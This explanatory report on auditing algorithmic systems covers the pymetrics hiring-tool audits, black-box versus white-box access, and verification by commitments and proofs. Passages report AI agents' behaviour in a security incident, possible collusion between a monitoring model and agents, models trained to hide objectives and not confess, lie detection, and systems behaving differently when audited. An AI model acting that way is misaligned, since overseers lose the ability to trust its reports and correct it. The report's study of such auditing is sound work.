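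In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned remedies were adequate. Greenblatt also attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a named OpenAI model. Most of the rest came from the internal model that the investigators could not query. They could therefore describe what that model's agents had done, but could not rerun the model under changed conditions to find out what had caused the behavior.

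According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants a full investigation to go further and establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. That could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also objected that the investigators had analysed the transcripts with one of the models involved. If that model had been colluding with the agents, its analysis could not be trusted.

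OpenAI was allowed to remove any non-public information from the published account except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state at the top that, apart from the places they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't see what was removed, but they learn that the people who saw it don't think it would change the findings.

### Audit reports written by a language model

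A language model can read a thousand pages in minutes and write a report full of citations. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tests whether the citations in such reports support the findings. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote ten reports on each of 60 passages from laws and policies about AI. The instructions for the ten reports were the same, but the supporting evidence differed.

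Some of the evidence came from the passage itself, such as selected phrases with notes on the issues they raised. Other evidence came from tools that summarise the internal activity of a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. In a control condition, Yoo gave the report-writing model internal evidence from a different case without telling it. Reviewers who had written their own analysis of each passage beforehand then helped to score 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. These are the averages for three kinds of evidence, and a high score is bad only in the last column:

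| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

With internal evidence alone, the reports were nearly as correct, but their claims were much less closely tied to the passage. Reports based on both kinds of evidence were slightly more useful than those based on notes alone, but the combined package also contained about seven times as many items, which may explain the difference.

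The most worrying result came from the control, which used evidence from the wrong case. Reviewers rated 39 of those 60 reports as largely correct in content but with severe misuse of evidence. The model could get the answer from the passage and attach irrelevant citations. Only three of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. Counting citations would not have exposed the problem either, because the model cited 9.7 items per report when the internal evidence was from the wrong case and 10.1 when it was from the right one.

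Qwen 2.5 7B is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the failure rate may not carry over to them. The passages also contained the right answers, which an auditor's vendor documents may not. If the answer has to come from the evidence, a report that relies on the wrong file is more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. An audit office that drafts reports with a language model can run Yoo's control by adding another vendor's test log to the documents and checking whether the draft cites it.

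## One hiring vendor examined through code, test data and real decisions

Auditors seldom get to compare code, paperwork and real decisions for the same product, but they can for the hiring tool made by pymetrics. University researchers read its code in 2020, a commercial auditor reviewed the vendor's own bias tests in 2023, and another university team published an analysis of more than four million applications in 2026. The first two groups passed the tool. The third found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions it could analyse, which is compatible with the earlier conclusions.

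### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games. One game, in which they pop balloons, is meant to show how much risk they tolerate. The software measures how people play, so nobody wins or loses.

pymetrics usually builds a separate model for each role. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role, chosen as high performers, play the games. The model learns to tell their play from that of other people in the company's database, and an applicant who plays like the staff gets a high score. The software recommends those above a cut-off, and the employer decides whom to interview. On average the tool doesn't recommend 42% of applications. Each position attracts about 2,400, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at the rest.

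The model never sees an applicant's race, but the staff it learns from may play the games in ways that are more common in one group. pymetrics says it therefore tests every model before release on past players who volunteered their race and sex. If a model breaks the four-fifths rule, the company builds another or abandons the attempt.

### Reading the code

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe a "cooperative audit" of that safeguard, in which outsiders worked with the company's permission and privileged access. The four auditors, from Northeastern University, asked five questions:

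1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could a client get around the test by supplying faulty or rigged data?
4. What stops a careless or dishonest employee from releasing an unfair model?
5. Does the company prepare its data in a way that makes the test misleading?

The auditors received internal manuals and eight of the files in which pymetrics staff build models. One file was a blank template and the others were from seven finished projects, but only one of those seven included its data. The auditors also watched an employee build and release a model.

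The test group for a model typically has more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The auditors found that the code ran the test correctly and that the models did not use race or sex. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the staff data, but were unable to. The software did not prevent an employee from skipping the test and uploading a model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable. Some groups had more missing game data than others, but filling the gaps in different ways barely changed the impact ratios. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed.

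pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and all the money arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. They kept their tests secret from the company, published the contract and budget, and could report bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix them. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, though it states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. In the fuller report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, removed the explanation of how the models are trained at the company's request.

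These terms made it hard for pymetrics to buy a favourable answer, but the company still influenced what the auditors examined. They agreed not to challenge its choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games measure anything useful for a job, how models customised for particular clients behaved, or whether pymetrics rechecked its models each year on actual applicants.

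### Checking the vendor's own test

In August 2022, the hiring-software company Harver announced that it had bought pymetrics (Harver, 2022). The following June, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gave the pymetrics tool a pass under New York City's hiring law. pymetrics had run the bias tests itself, on applications from 2022. BABL AI reviewed the documents, interviewed staff and inspected samples of the data. Across all the models tested, 50.7% of Black applicants and 55.4% of white applicants scored at least 50 out of 100, an impact ratio of 0.915.

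Some of the published figures can't be right, which suggests that nobody checked whether the table added up. The summary lists 197,821 men, but its breakdown by race and sex adds up to 237,416, probably because someone swapped the labels for men and women. It also gives selection rates of 57.4% for white men and 59.8% for white women, but only 55.4% for all white applicants. The overall rate could be that low only if the tool had rejected practically all of the 8,286 white applicants whose sex was unknown. More likely, the calculation included those people in the total but left out their recommendations. Removing them from the total would raise the Black–white ratio to about 0.94, so the tool would still pass.

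In a public summary of a New York City audit, Harver states that candidates of different sexes and racial backgrounds have "nearly equal chances of advancing". This fairly describes the pooled figures, but an applicant needs to know her chances at the job she applied for, which pooled figures don't show.

### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani et al., 2026) analyzes records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data and could ask only for the removal of confidential information before publication. With all positions pooled, the selection rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had also pooled their data and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny.

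The new team then analysed each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions they could analyse for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. After a correction for multiple testing, 82 (10.6%) remained. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to those 82 positions, or 25.9% of all the applications they made.

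If the tool had recommended Black applicants at these positions at the same rate as the group it recommended most often, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain these disparities, since the same method found adverse impact against white applicants in only 1.9% of positions before the correction and 0.5% after it.

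Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of applications from Asian applicants. The positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.8% of applications from Black women. That figure is higher partly because each group's rate is compared with the highest rate among a larger number of groups, but it concerns a combination of race and gender, which the 2020 auditors had agreed not to test.

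### What pooling hides

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| **Both jobs** | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool has adverse impact against white applicants for the warehouse job and against Black applicants for the finance job, and both gaps are statistically significant. Pooling the two jobs cancels out these gaps and makes the results look perfectly equal.

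Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, used a similar example when she told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that this was "roughly the pattern we found". The study's figures suggest a less symmetrical pattern. After the correction, only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants. Pooling seems mainly to have diluted the large gaps. Spread over all Black applicants' applications, the shortfall of 11,513 recommendations comes to 7.4 per 100. The pooled gap between Black and white applicants is 5.8 per 100, so differences in the other direction probably cancelled out only a little. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers measured the shortfall against the most selected group at each position, which wasn't always white applicants.)

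Even combining positions by broad occupation hid most of the disparities. The ratio then fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so the separate analysis is the relevant one for an employer. It seems pymetrics knew this, since its internal procedure, which Wilson and colleagues quote, requires staff to test each combination of position and location separately. New York City's rules, however, let a vendor pool data from several employers.

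Analysing each position separately makes the samples small. Judging from the percentages, Black applicants submitted about 155,000 applications, an average of at most 200 for each position analysed. Reliably detecting a gap between 50% and 40% takes 388 per group, about twice as many. The researchers could therefore have missed many real disparities, and the 690 positions they did not flag have not been shown to comply.

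### How a model can pass its test and fail in use

The test group contains equal numbers of people from each demographic group. This helps an auditor compare small groups, but the people in each group may still differ from those who apply for a particular job.

For example, suppose a model recommends 70% of people who play quickly and 30% of those who play slowly. In the test group, half of the Black players and half of the white players are quick, so the model recommends 50% of each. Among the applicants for one job, 60% of the white applicants but only 30% of the Black applicants are quick. The model then recommends 54% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.78, so it has adverse impact even though the code ran the test correctly.

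Wilson and colleagues saw this risk. They could not establish whether the test group resembled real job seekers, but were partly reassured by the company's statement that it rechecked models on actual applicants and replaced any that failed. They had agreed not to audit this recheck. Their passing verdict therefore covered only the safeguard used before release, and nobody outside the company had verified the one meant to work afterwards.

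The small number of projects examined would also have limited any claim about results. pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects in 2020, and picked five of the seven finished ones at random. If 10.6% of models had adverse impact in use, a random sample of five would include none of those models 57% of the time.

Another possible weakness is that pymetrics searches through many versions of a model for one that passes, so it can end up choosing one that passed by chance. But with about 2,000 people from each racial group, chance typically shifts the measured ratio by only about 0.03. That could be enough to pass a model just beyond the limit, but it can't explain an average gap of 29 points.

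Bana guesses that the games pick up behaviour that acts as a proxy for race. She points out that someone living in poverty may have a very different attitude to risk from someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that many of the workforces used to train the models were not very diverse. She stresses that the study contains no causal evidence.

The annual rechecks may have failed to catch the disparities, or they may have worked and the data may include recommendations that faulty models made before pymetrics replaced them. The published results don't show which happened, but the company's dated recheck reports for the 82 positions could. An auditor would also want to know which groups each recheck left out, because the company's procedure excludes any group that makes up less than 2% of a position's data.

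Harver did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Missing race data and the choice of cut-off

About 60% of the applicants in the 2026 study have no recorded race, although pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. One possible reason for the difference is that employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for demographic data, so the data can be missing for everyone who applied to a given employer.

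Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, because they left out positions with too few answers and could not count affected applicants who had not stated their race. That is reasonable for the total number of people affected, but for a single position the missing answers could push the result either way. Suppose 100 Black people apply, 40 state their race, and the tool recommends 16 of those 40. If it recommends 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.67. But if it also recommends 36 of the 60 Black applicants who did not answer, the true rate for Black applicants is 52% and the ratio is 0.87. Applicants answer the survey straight after the games, so those who decline are at least not reacting to a rejection.

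The results also depend on the cut-off score. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its publications and advised them to do. Some employers instead sort applicants into three or five bands, and may interview only the top one. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. With a cut-off at the higher group's average, the tool selects 50% of that group and 42% of the other, a ratio of 0.84. If the employer raises the cut-off by half a standard deviation, the rates fall to 31% and 24% and the ratio to 0.78, so the same model can comply with the four-fifths rule for one client but not for another.

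The four-fifths rule is also American, and many of these positions were outside the United States. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, while 54% gave none, and the most common city in the data was London. The number of positions with adverse impact is therefore not a count of possible violations of US law.

### Rejected by every employer

An audit of one position can't show what happens to someone who applies for several. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. If two employers share a model, an applicant who fails at one will fail at the other.

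Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 42%, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Of those who applied for exactly ten, 4% were rejected every time, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people apply for only a few jobs. The simulation suggests that an applicant would need to apply for about 25 jobs to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected for all of them, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

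Repeated rejection doesn't show that the tool is wrong, because a good test would also reject an unsuitable person repeatedly. The researchers contrast their results with Kline and colleagues' experiment, where rejections by different employers were close to independent. This contrast is poor evidence that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections, because the experiment's invented applicants had résumés designed to be similarly appealing, so employers had no consistently weak candidates to reject.

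### Whether the games predict performance

Neither university team measured whether people with high scores do the job better. The 2020 auditors, who were computer scientists, considered the question beyond their expertise. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of validation results, and they urged the company to publish it. The 2026 team had no data on applicants' abilities or later performance.

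This gap limits what anyone can conclude about the 82 positions. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. Legality also depends on whether the test serves a real business need and whether a less discriminatory test would serve it equally well. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built such tests at a similar cost.

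The way the models learn doesn't answer the question either, because a model that can distinguish a company's best staff from other players may have learned what makes those staff good at the job, or only what they happened to have in common when the company hired them. Bana advises employers to find out by letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage, and to repeat this regularly because the work is likely to change faster than the algorithm.

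## How much access an auditor needs, and whether the tested system is the one in use

The auditors who read pymetrics' code in 2020 had more access than most outsiders get, and they passed the tool. The researchers who later found adverse impact in 82 positions worked mainly from records of its recommendations. More access doesn't guarantee a better audit, but researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn without it. Even with more access, an auditor may examine a different system from the one that makes decisions about people.

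### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, mainly because an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs will make a system fail. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output and use this to search for failures directly. A black-box auditor can estimate these effects, but only roughly and with many more queries.

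Weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor who suspects a model of treating conservatives and liberals differently could send it messages from both and compare the replies, but that covers only the messages she thought of. With white-box access she could train a classifier on the model's internal values to tell which users had revealed conservative views and which liberal ones. If the classifier couldn't do it, she would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to either side. (The classifier might also fail because it is too weak, so this evidence isn't conclusive.)

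Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the necessary minimum because an output comes from one particular model, whereas the same code and data can produce many different models. They also argue that a query test works the same way on a decision tree and on a neural network, so a regulator can apply one standard to every vendor and repeat the test when a vendor changes its design. Auditors who rely on a model's internals may have to redesign their tests after such a change.

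Each argument suits some questions better than others. An auditor can use a system's outputs to check whether women get fewer interviews than men, without access to the weights. To find out whether a language model behaves dangerously in rare situations, an auditor mostly needs to know how it would respond to inputs that nobody has tried, and Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument there.

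Developers often object that deeper access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without letting them copy the model. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues suspect that a developer's employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than its auditors, because rivals regularly try to recruit those employees.

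### What extra access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied each probe's size, its number of queries and its access to the model. Probes with the least access received only the model's decisions or replies. Others also received its scores, and those with more access received hidden layers too, the intermediate values a neural network calculates between input and output. The researchers revealed these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

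One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and held some back to test the probes. For all but the smallest probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because estimating averages more accurately mainly requires more outputs. More access can still reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In the sequential test described earlier, seeing scores roughly halved that number.

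In a second task, Goyal and colleagues tested whether the probes could detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

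Probes given only the decisions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. A "yes" alone reveals nothing about the input that produced it. On average, access to the score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing it to roughly 0.69. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

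The probes in this task relied on internal values that the developer supplied with each answer. An auditor who has a copy of the model doesn't need such probes, because she can run the query herself and compare the answers. But she then has to verify that her copy is the model in use.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the instructions told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The table shows the average AUROC:

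| | 100 example replies | 3,000 example replies |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on 100 examples than a probe with no hidden layers did on 3,000. Each further layer improved the score by 0.01 or less on average.

These results did not carry over to other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes had learned from, but 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds, such as a model falsely claiming not to know an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose. Training the probes on more examples usually made them slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason.

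The drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.67 could mean that the detector misses most lies. Suppose its scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves with the same spread, and the auditor sets it to flag 5% of honest replies. It would catch about 95% of lies at an AUROC of 0.99, but only about 15% at 0.67.

The classifiers in the first two tasks were also much simpler than most systems that auditors worry about. Each had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, and was trained on synthetic data. The largest probes were more than 100 times the size of the models they audited, whereas a probe used to audit a large language model would be much smaller than the model. A real auditor also doesn't have a thousand similar models with known fairness gaps to learn from. The charts that compare resources show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen on the test data, so they overstate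 how well the probes typically perform.

The two main patterns for classifiers, but not the exact figures, probably hold more widely, because there are good reasons for the patterns that don't depend on a model's size.

### Hidden objectives and planted flaws

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team was restricted to queries, so its failure could also be due to a lack of skill or bad luck. The result also doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the training data explains the difference.

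Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger contest with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model repeatedly with different tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

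With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool was black-box and raised the success rate to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text. No white-box tool did as well. One of them, which adjusted the target's internal numerical values to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

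Access to a model's internals is therefore of limited use to an investigator who can't interpret them. The agent in this test had no training data to examine, and a more capable agent might have done better. The best black-box tool bypassed the chat format, so it also required more access than an ordinary chat window gives. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

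Queries may be nearly sufficient for auditing simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. In some copies, a group of patients whose risk should have been 50% got a prediction of 27%. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only queries that returned risk scores, and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed copies. It also audited two neural networks with access to their weights, but its descriptions of them were hardly more accurate than with queries alone.

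A script the researchers wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. The flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the study can't show how well a language model would find a flaw nobody had anticipated.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something that was present in the model but too small to pass the check, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find. GPT-6 Astra made more reports about models without planted flaws (an average of 17.3 per run) than about models with them (10.0). An employer couldn't tell from the length of such a list whether the tool was sound, so the auditor has to test each reported problem with further queries.

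These results support Cen and Alur's view for scoring tools with a few dozen inputs, at least when the auditor is looking for large errors or differences in rates. For language models, the results justify asking for more access than a chat window, but they don't justify assuming that an auditor with access to the weights will find whatever is hidden.

### How the tested and deployed systems come apart

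A tested system may differ from the deployed one for innocent reasons. A vendor may retrain its model after the audit, or give the auditor a test server with a cut-off of 0.5 when the employer uses 0.6. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a researcher who used YouTube's data interface to find out whether the site recommended videos from the Islamic State group. The results could not show whether people with an established viewing history got the same recommendations.

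A provider may also save money by secretly replacing the advertised system with a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examine how customers of a language-model service could tell whether this had happened. Even if the service's outputs differ from those of an authentic copy, that doesn't prove substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also change a model's outputs through undocumented settings, such as default instructions.

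The most serious possibility is that a system, or the company running it, behaves differently when it is being audited. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) cites research from the 2024 European Parliament elections that found significant discrepancies between the data from TikTok's official interface and what the public saw. These discrepancies don't prove an intention to mislead, but detecting them required a second source to compare with the interface.

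Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who relies on a single interface controlled by the company can't detect a substitute model that meets the standard, however many queries she sends. Access to the weights wouldn't solve this problem either, since a company could hand over the weights of a model it doesn't use.

### Checks that the company does not control

One safeguard is to test without warning, through the channel that ordinary people use, as Kline and colleagues did with invented job applications and Global Witness did with adverts. For language models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the service with an authentic copy, using queries that don't stand out as tests. An auditor who has to use an official interface should send queries one at a time. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*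 (2025) notes that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the queries before it answers any. The paper also proposes comparing the answers with what the auditor already knows about which answers are likely.

Platforms' measures against fake accounts can disrupt unannounced tests. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts to check whether earlier findings still held, and concluded that such findings are hard to reproduce and remain valid only briefly. TikTok banned five of the accounts near the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In some countries, including Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit at all. They suspect that faulty proxy servers, which placed some accounts in the wrong country, may have contributed.

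An auditor can also compare test results with applicants' own records. If randomly chosen applicants share their applications and scores, she can submit the same applications through the vendor's test interface. If all the scores match, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the share of applicants whose scores would differ. The vendor must not know in advance whose applications she will use. A mismatch may mean only that the vendor has updated the model, so she also needs to know which version produced each score.

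Real records rarely match the test data so neatly. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues ran a simulation in which the auditor had to infer gender from names, with 94.2% accuracy. Under their model, wrong guesses would cause about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons even if the company were honest. The chance of 13 or more would be only about 3%, so 13 mismatches would be good grounds for suspicion. With 750 queries, including the 127 comparisons, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation.

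The company must not supply the estimate of how accurate the guesses are, because it could then blame real discrepancies on bad guesses. Records from the company may also be incomplete. When the TikTok researchers requested their accounts' data under EU privacy law, the viewing histories matched almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing.

A company may have changed its model even if it repeats all its earlier answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) treats an audit as resistant to manipulation only if every model consistent with the recorded answers would have nearly the same fairness gap. An auditor can't establish this without knowing what kind of model the company uses, because if the model could be almost anything, the auditor can learn little from a few hundred answers about how it treats people the audit didn't cover.

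### Commitments and cryptographic proofs

A company can also bind itself to one version of its model by publishing a cryptographic commitment at the time of the audit. The commitment is a code calculated from the model's weights and a random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company can't feasibly find a different model that matches it. An inspector who later obtains the model can therefore check whether it is the same one. The code alone doesn't show that the company uses this model to make decisions.

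A zero-knowledge proof can provide that link. It allows one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the example of an insurer that wants to keep secret the model it uses to approve claims. A full check has three steps:

1. The insurer publishes a commitment to its model.
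2. The auditor supplies test cases, and the insurer proves that the committed model meets the required standard on them.
3. With each later decision, the insurer gives the customer a proof that the committed model produced it from her data.

If the vendor of the hiring tool did this, the rejected applicant could verify that the audited model had given her a score of 0.46 without the vendor revealing the model's weights. *FairProof* (2024) and *FairZK* (2025) present systems that combine commitments with proofs of fairness. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) adds an audit of the answers given to real clients, to stop a company from showing the auditor one model and using another in practice.

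A valid proof can still mislead. Luck and colleagues show that a model that meets a standard on test cases its owner already knew may not meet it on new ones. The company should therefore commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases. The proof also covers only the model's calculation, not the rest of the deployed system. It would not reveal that the software had failed to read 500 women's résumés, because the model never scored them.

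According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, current regulation does not provide for zero-knowledge proofs. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that could show which model a provider is running, but providers would have to agree to install it, and it requires trade-offs between security and speed.

### Making the owner do most of the work

An auditor can also have the model's owner do most of the work without having to trust the owner. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) describes a way to do this using an interactive proof, in which the owner makes a claim and the auditor tests it with questions the owner can't predict.

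Suppose the owner claims that a model is wrong in 5% of 10,000 test cases, when the real figure is 7%. The auditor asks for a list of the results for every case. To make the list agree with the claim, the owner has to misreport at least 200 cases, or 2%. If the auditor rechecks 150 cases at random, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Without the list, she would have to evaluate about 1,500 cases herself to distinguish 5% from 7% with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

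In general, to verify a rate to within a margin d, the owner evaluates about 1/d² cases and the auditor about 1/d. Leaving aside constant factors, a margin of one percentage point means 10,000 cases for the owner and 100 for the auditor. Couteau and colleagues prove that no such method can do substantially better. Their protocol needs about as many evaluations as the simple recheck, but the owner doesn't have to send the whole list.

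The auditor saves less work when the test cases come from real people, because she still has to collect about 1/d² fresh cases herself, although she needs to evaluate only about 1/d of them. If a public program generates synthetic cases instead, the parties can agree on the model and the rules, then use a future lottery draw to determine the test set. The owner evaluates the cases once, and any number of auditors can check the results with little work.

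However, a certificate based on synthetic cases applies only to the synthetic population, and it is most likely to mislead about small groups. If 5% of the generated applicants are deaf and 1% of all generated applicants are unrealistic, the unrealistic ones could all be deaf. One in five deaf applicants would then be unrealistic, and the group's selection rate could be wrong by as much as 20 percentage points.

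The protocol also requires the owner and the auditor to judge outputs in nearly the same way. The margin has to be more than twice their average disagreement. If they disagree in 3% of cases about whether a rejection was fair, the protocol can't verify an unfairness rate to within 6 percentage points or less.

Couteau and colleagues also assume that the owner fixes the model before anyone chooses the test cases. The protocol doesn't enforce this, so the owner would also have to publish a commitment. Each update to the model requires a new certificate.

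## Turning several kinds of evidence into a level of assurance

Even a sound certificate covers only one measurable claim about one version of a model. An auditor who has to vouch for a whole hiring process may have a test result, a year of the employer's files, the vendor's documents and notes from interviews. Accountants have long had to turn such mixed evidence into a single published opinion, and auditors of algorithms have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

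### Reasonable and limited assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing rules for accountants. Its general standard for subjects other than past financial accounts, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states outright what she concluded, for example that the tool met the four-fifths rule last year. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything she found leads her to believe that the vendor's account is materially wrong.

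An auditor giving limited assurance might interview staff and check that the yearly figures look plausible, without testing the vendor's safeguards. Her report must state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance and summarise what she did. Readers need that summary because an auditor who examined 30 applications and one who examined 3,000 could both write that they found nothing wrong.

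The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, requires auditors to have reasonable assurance before concluding either that a platform complied with a rule or that it broke one. If the evidence is too weak to support either conclusion, the auditor must explain why in the report.

Under ISAE 3000, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period the auditor examined, whichever level of assurance it gives. It does not guarantee that the process will keep working after that.

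### Enough evidence, and the right evidence

Auditors judge evidence by its quantity, which the IAASB calls sufficiency, and by its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability. Under the IAASB's standard, collecting more evidence may not make up for poor quality. A million queries to a test server with the wrong cut-off may produce accurate results, but they have little relevance to the applicants the employer rejected. A signed letter in which the vendor declares its tool fair is relevant but not very reliable, and under the standard it is never sufficient by itself.

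Under the standard, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the organisation, when the auditor observes it herself rather than hearing it from someone else, and when it was recorded at the time rather than recalled later. All of these generalisations have exceptions. For example, an outside source may be biased or know very little. Missing information can also count as evidence, such as when a vendor refuses to sign a statement that it has handed over everything relevant.

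The European Commission's definition of a misstatement includes errors in the testing environment that a company provides. A platform therefore makes a misstatement if it gives the auditor a test server with different settings from the live service, even if the difference is accidental.

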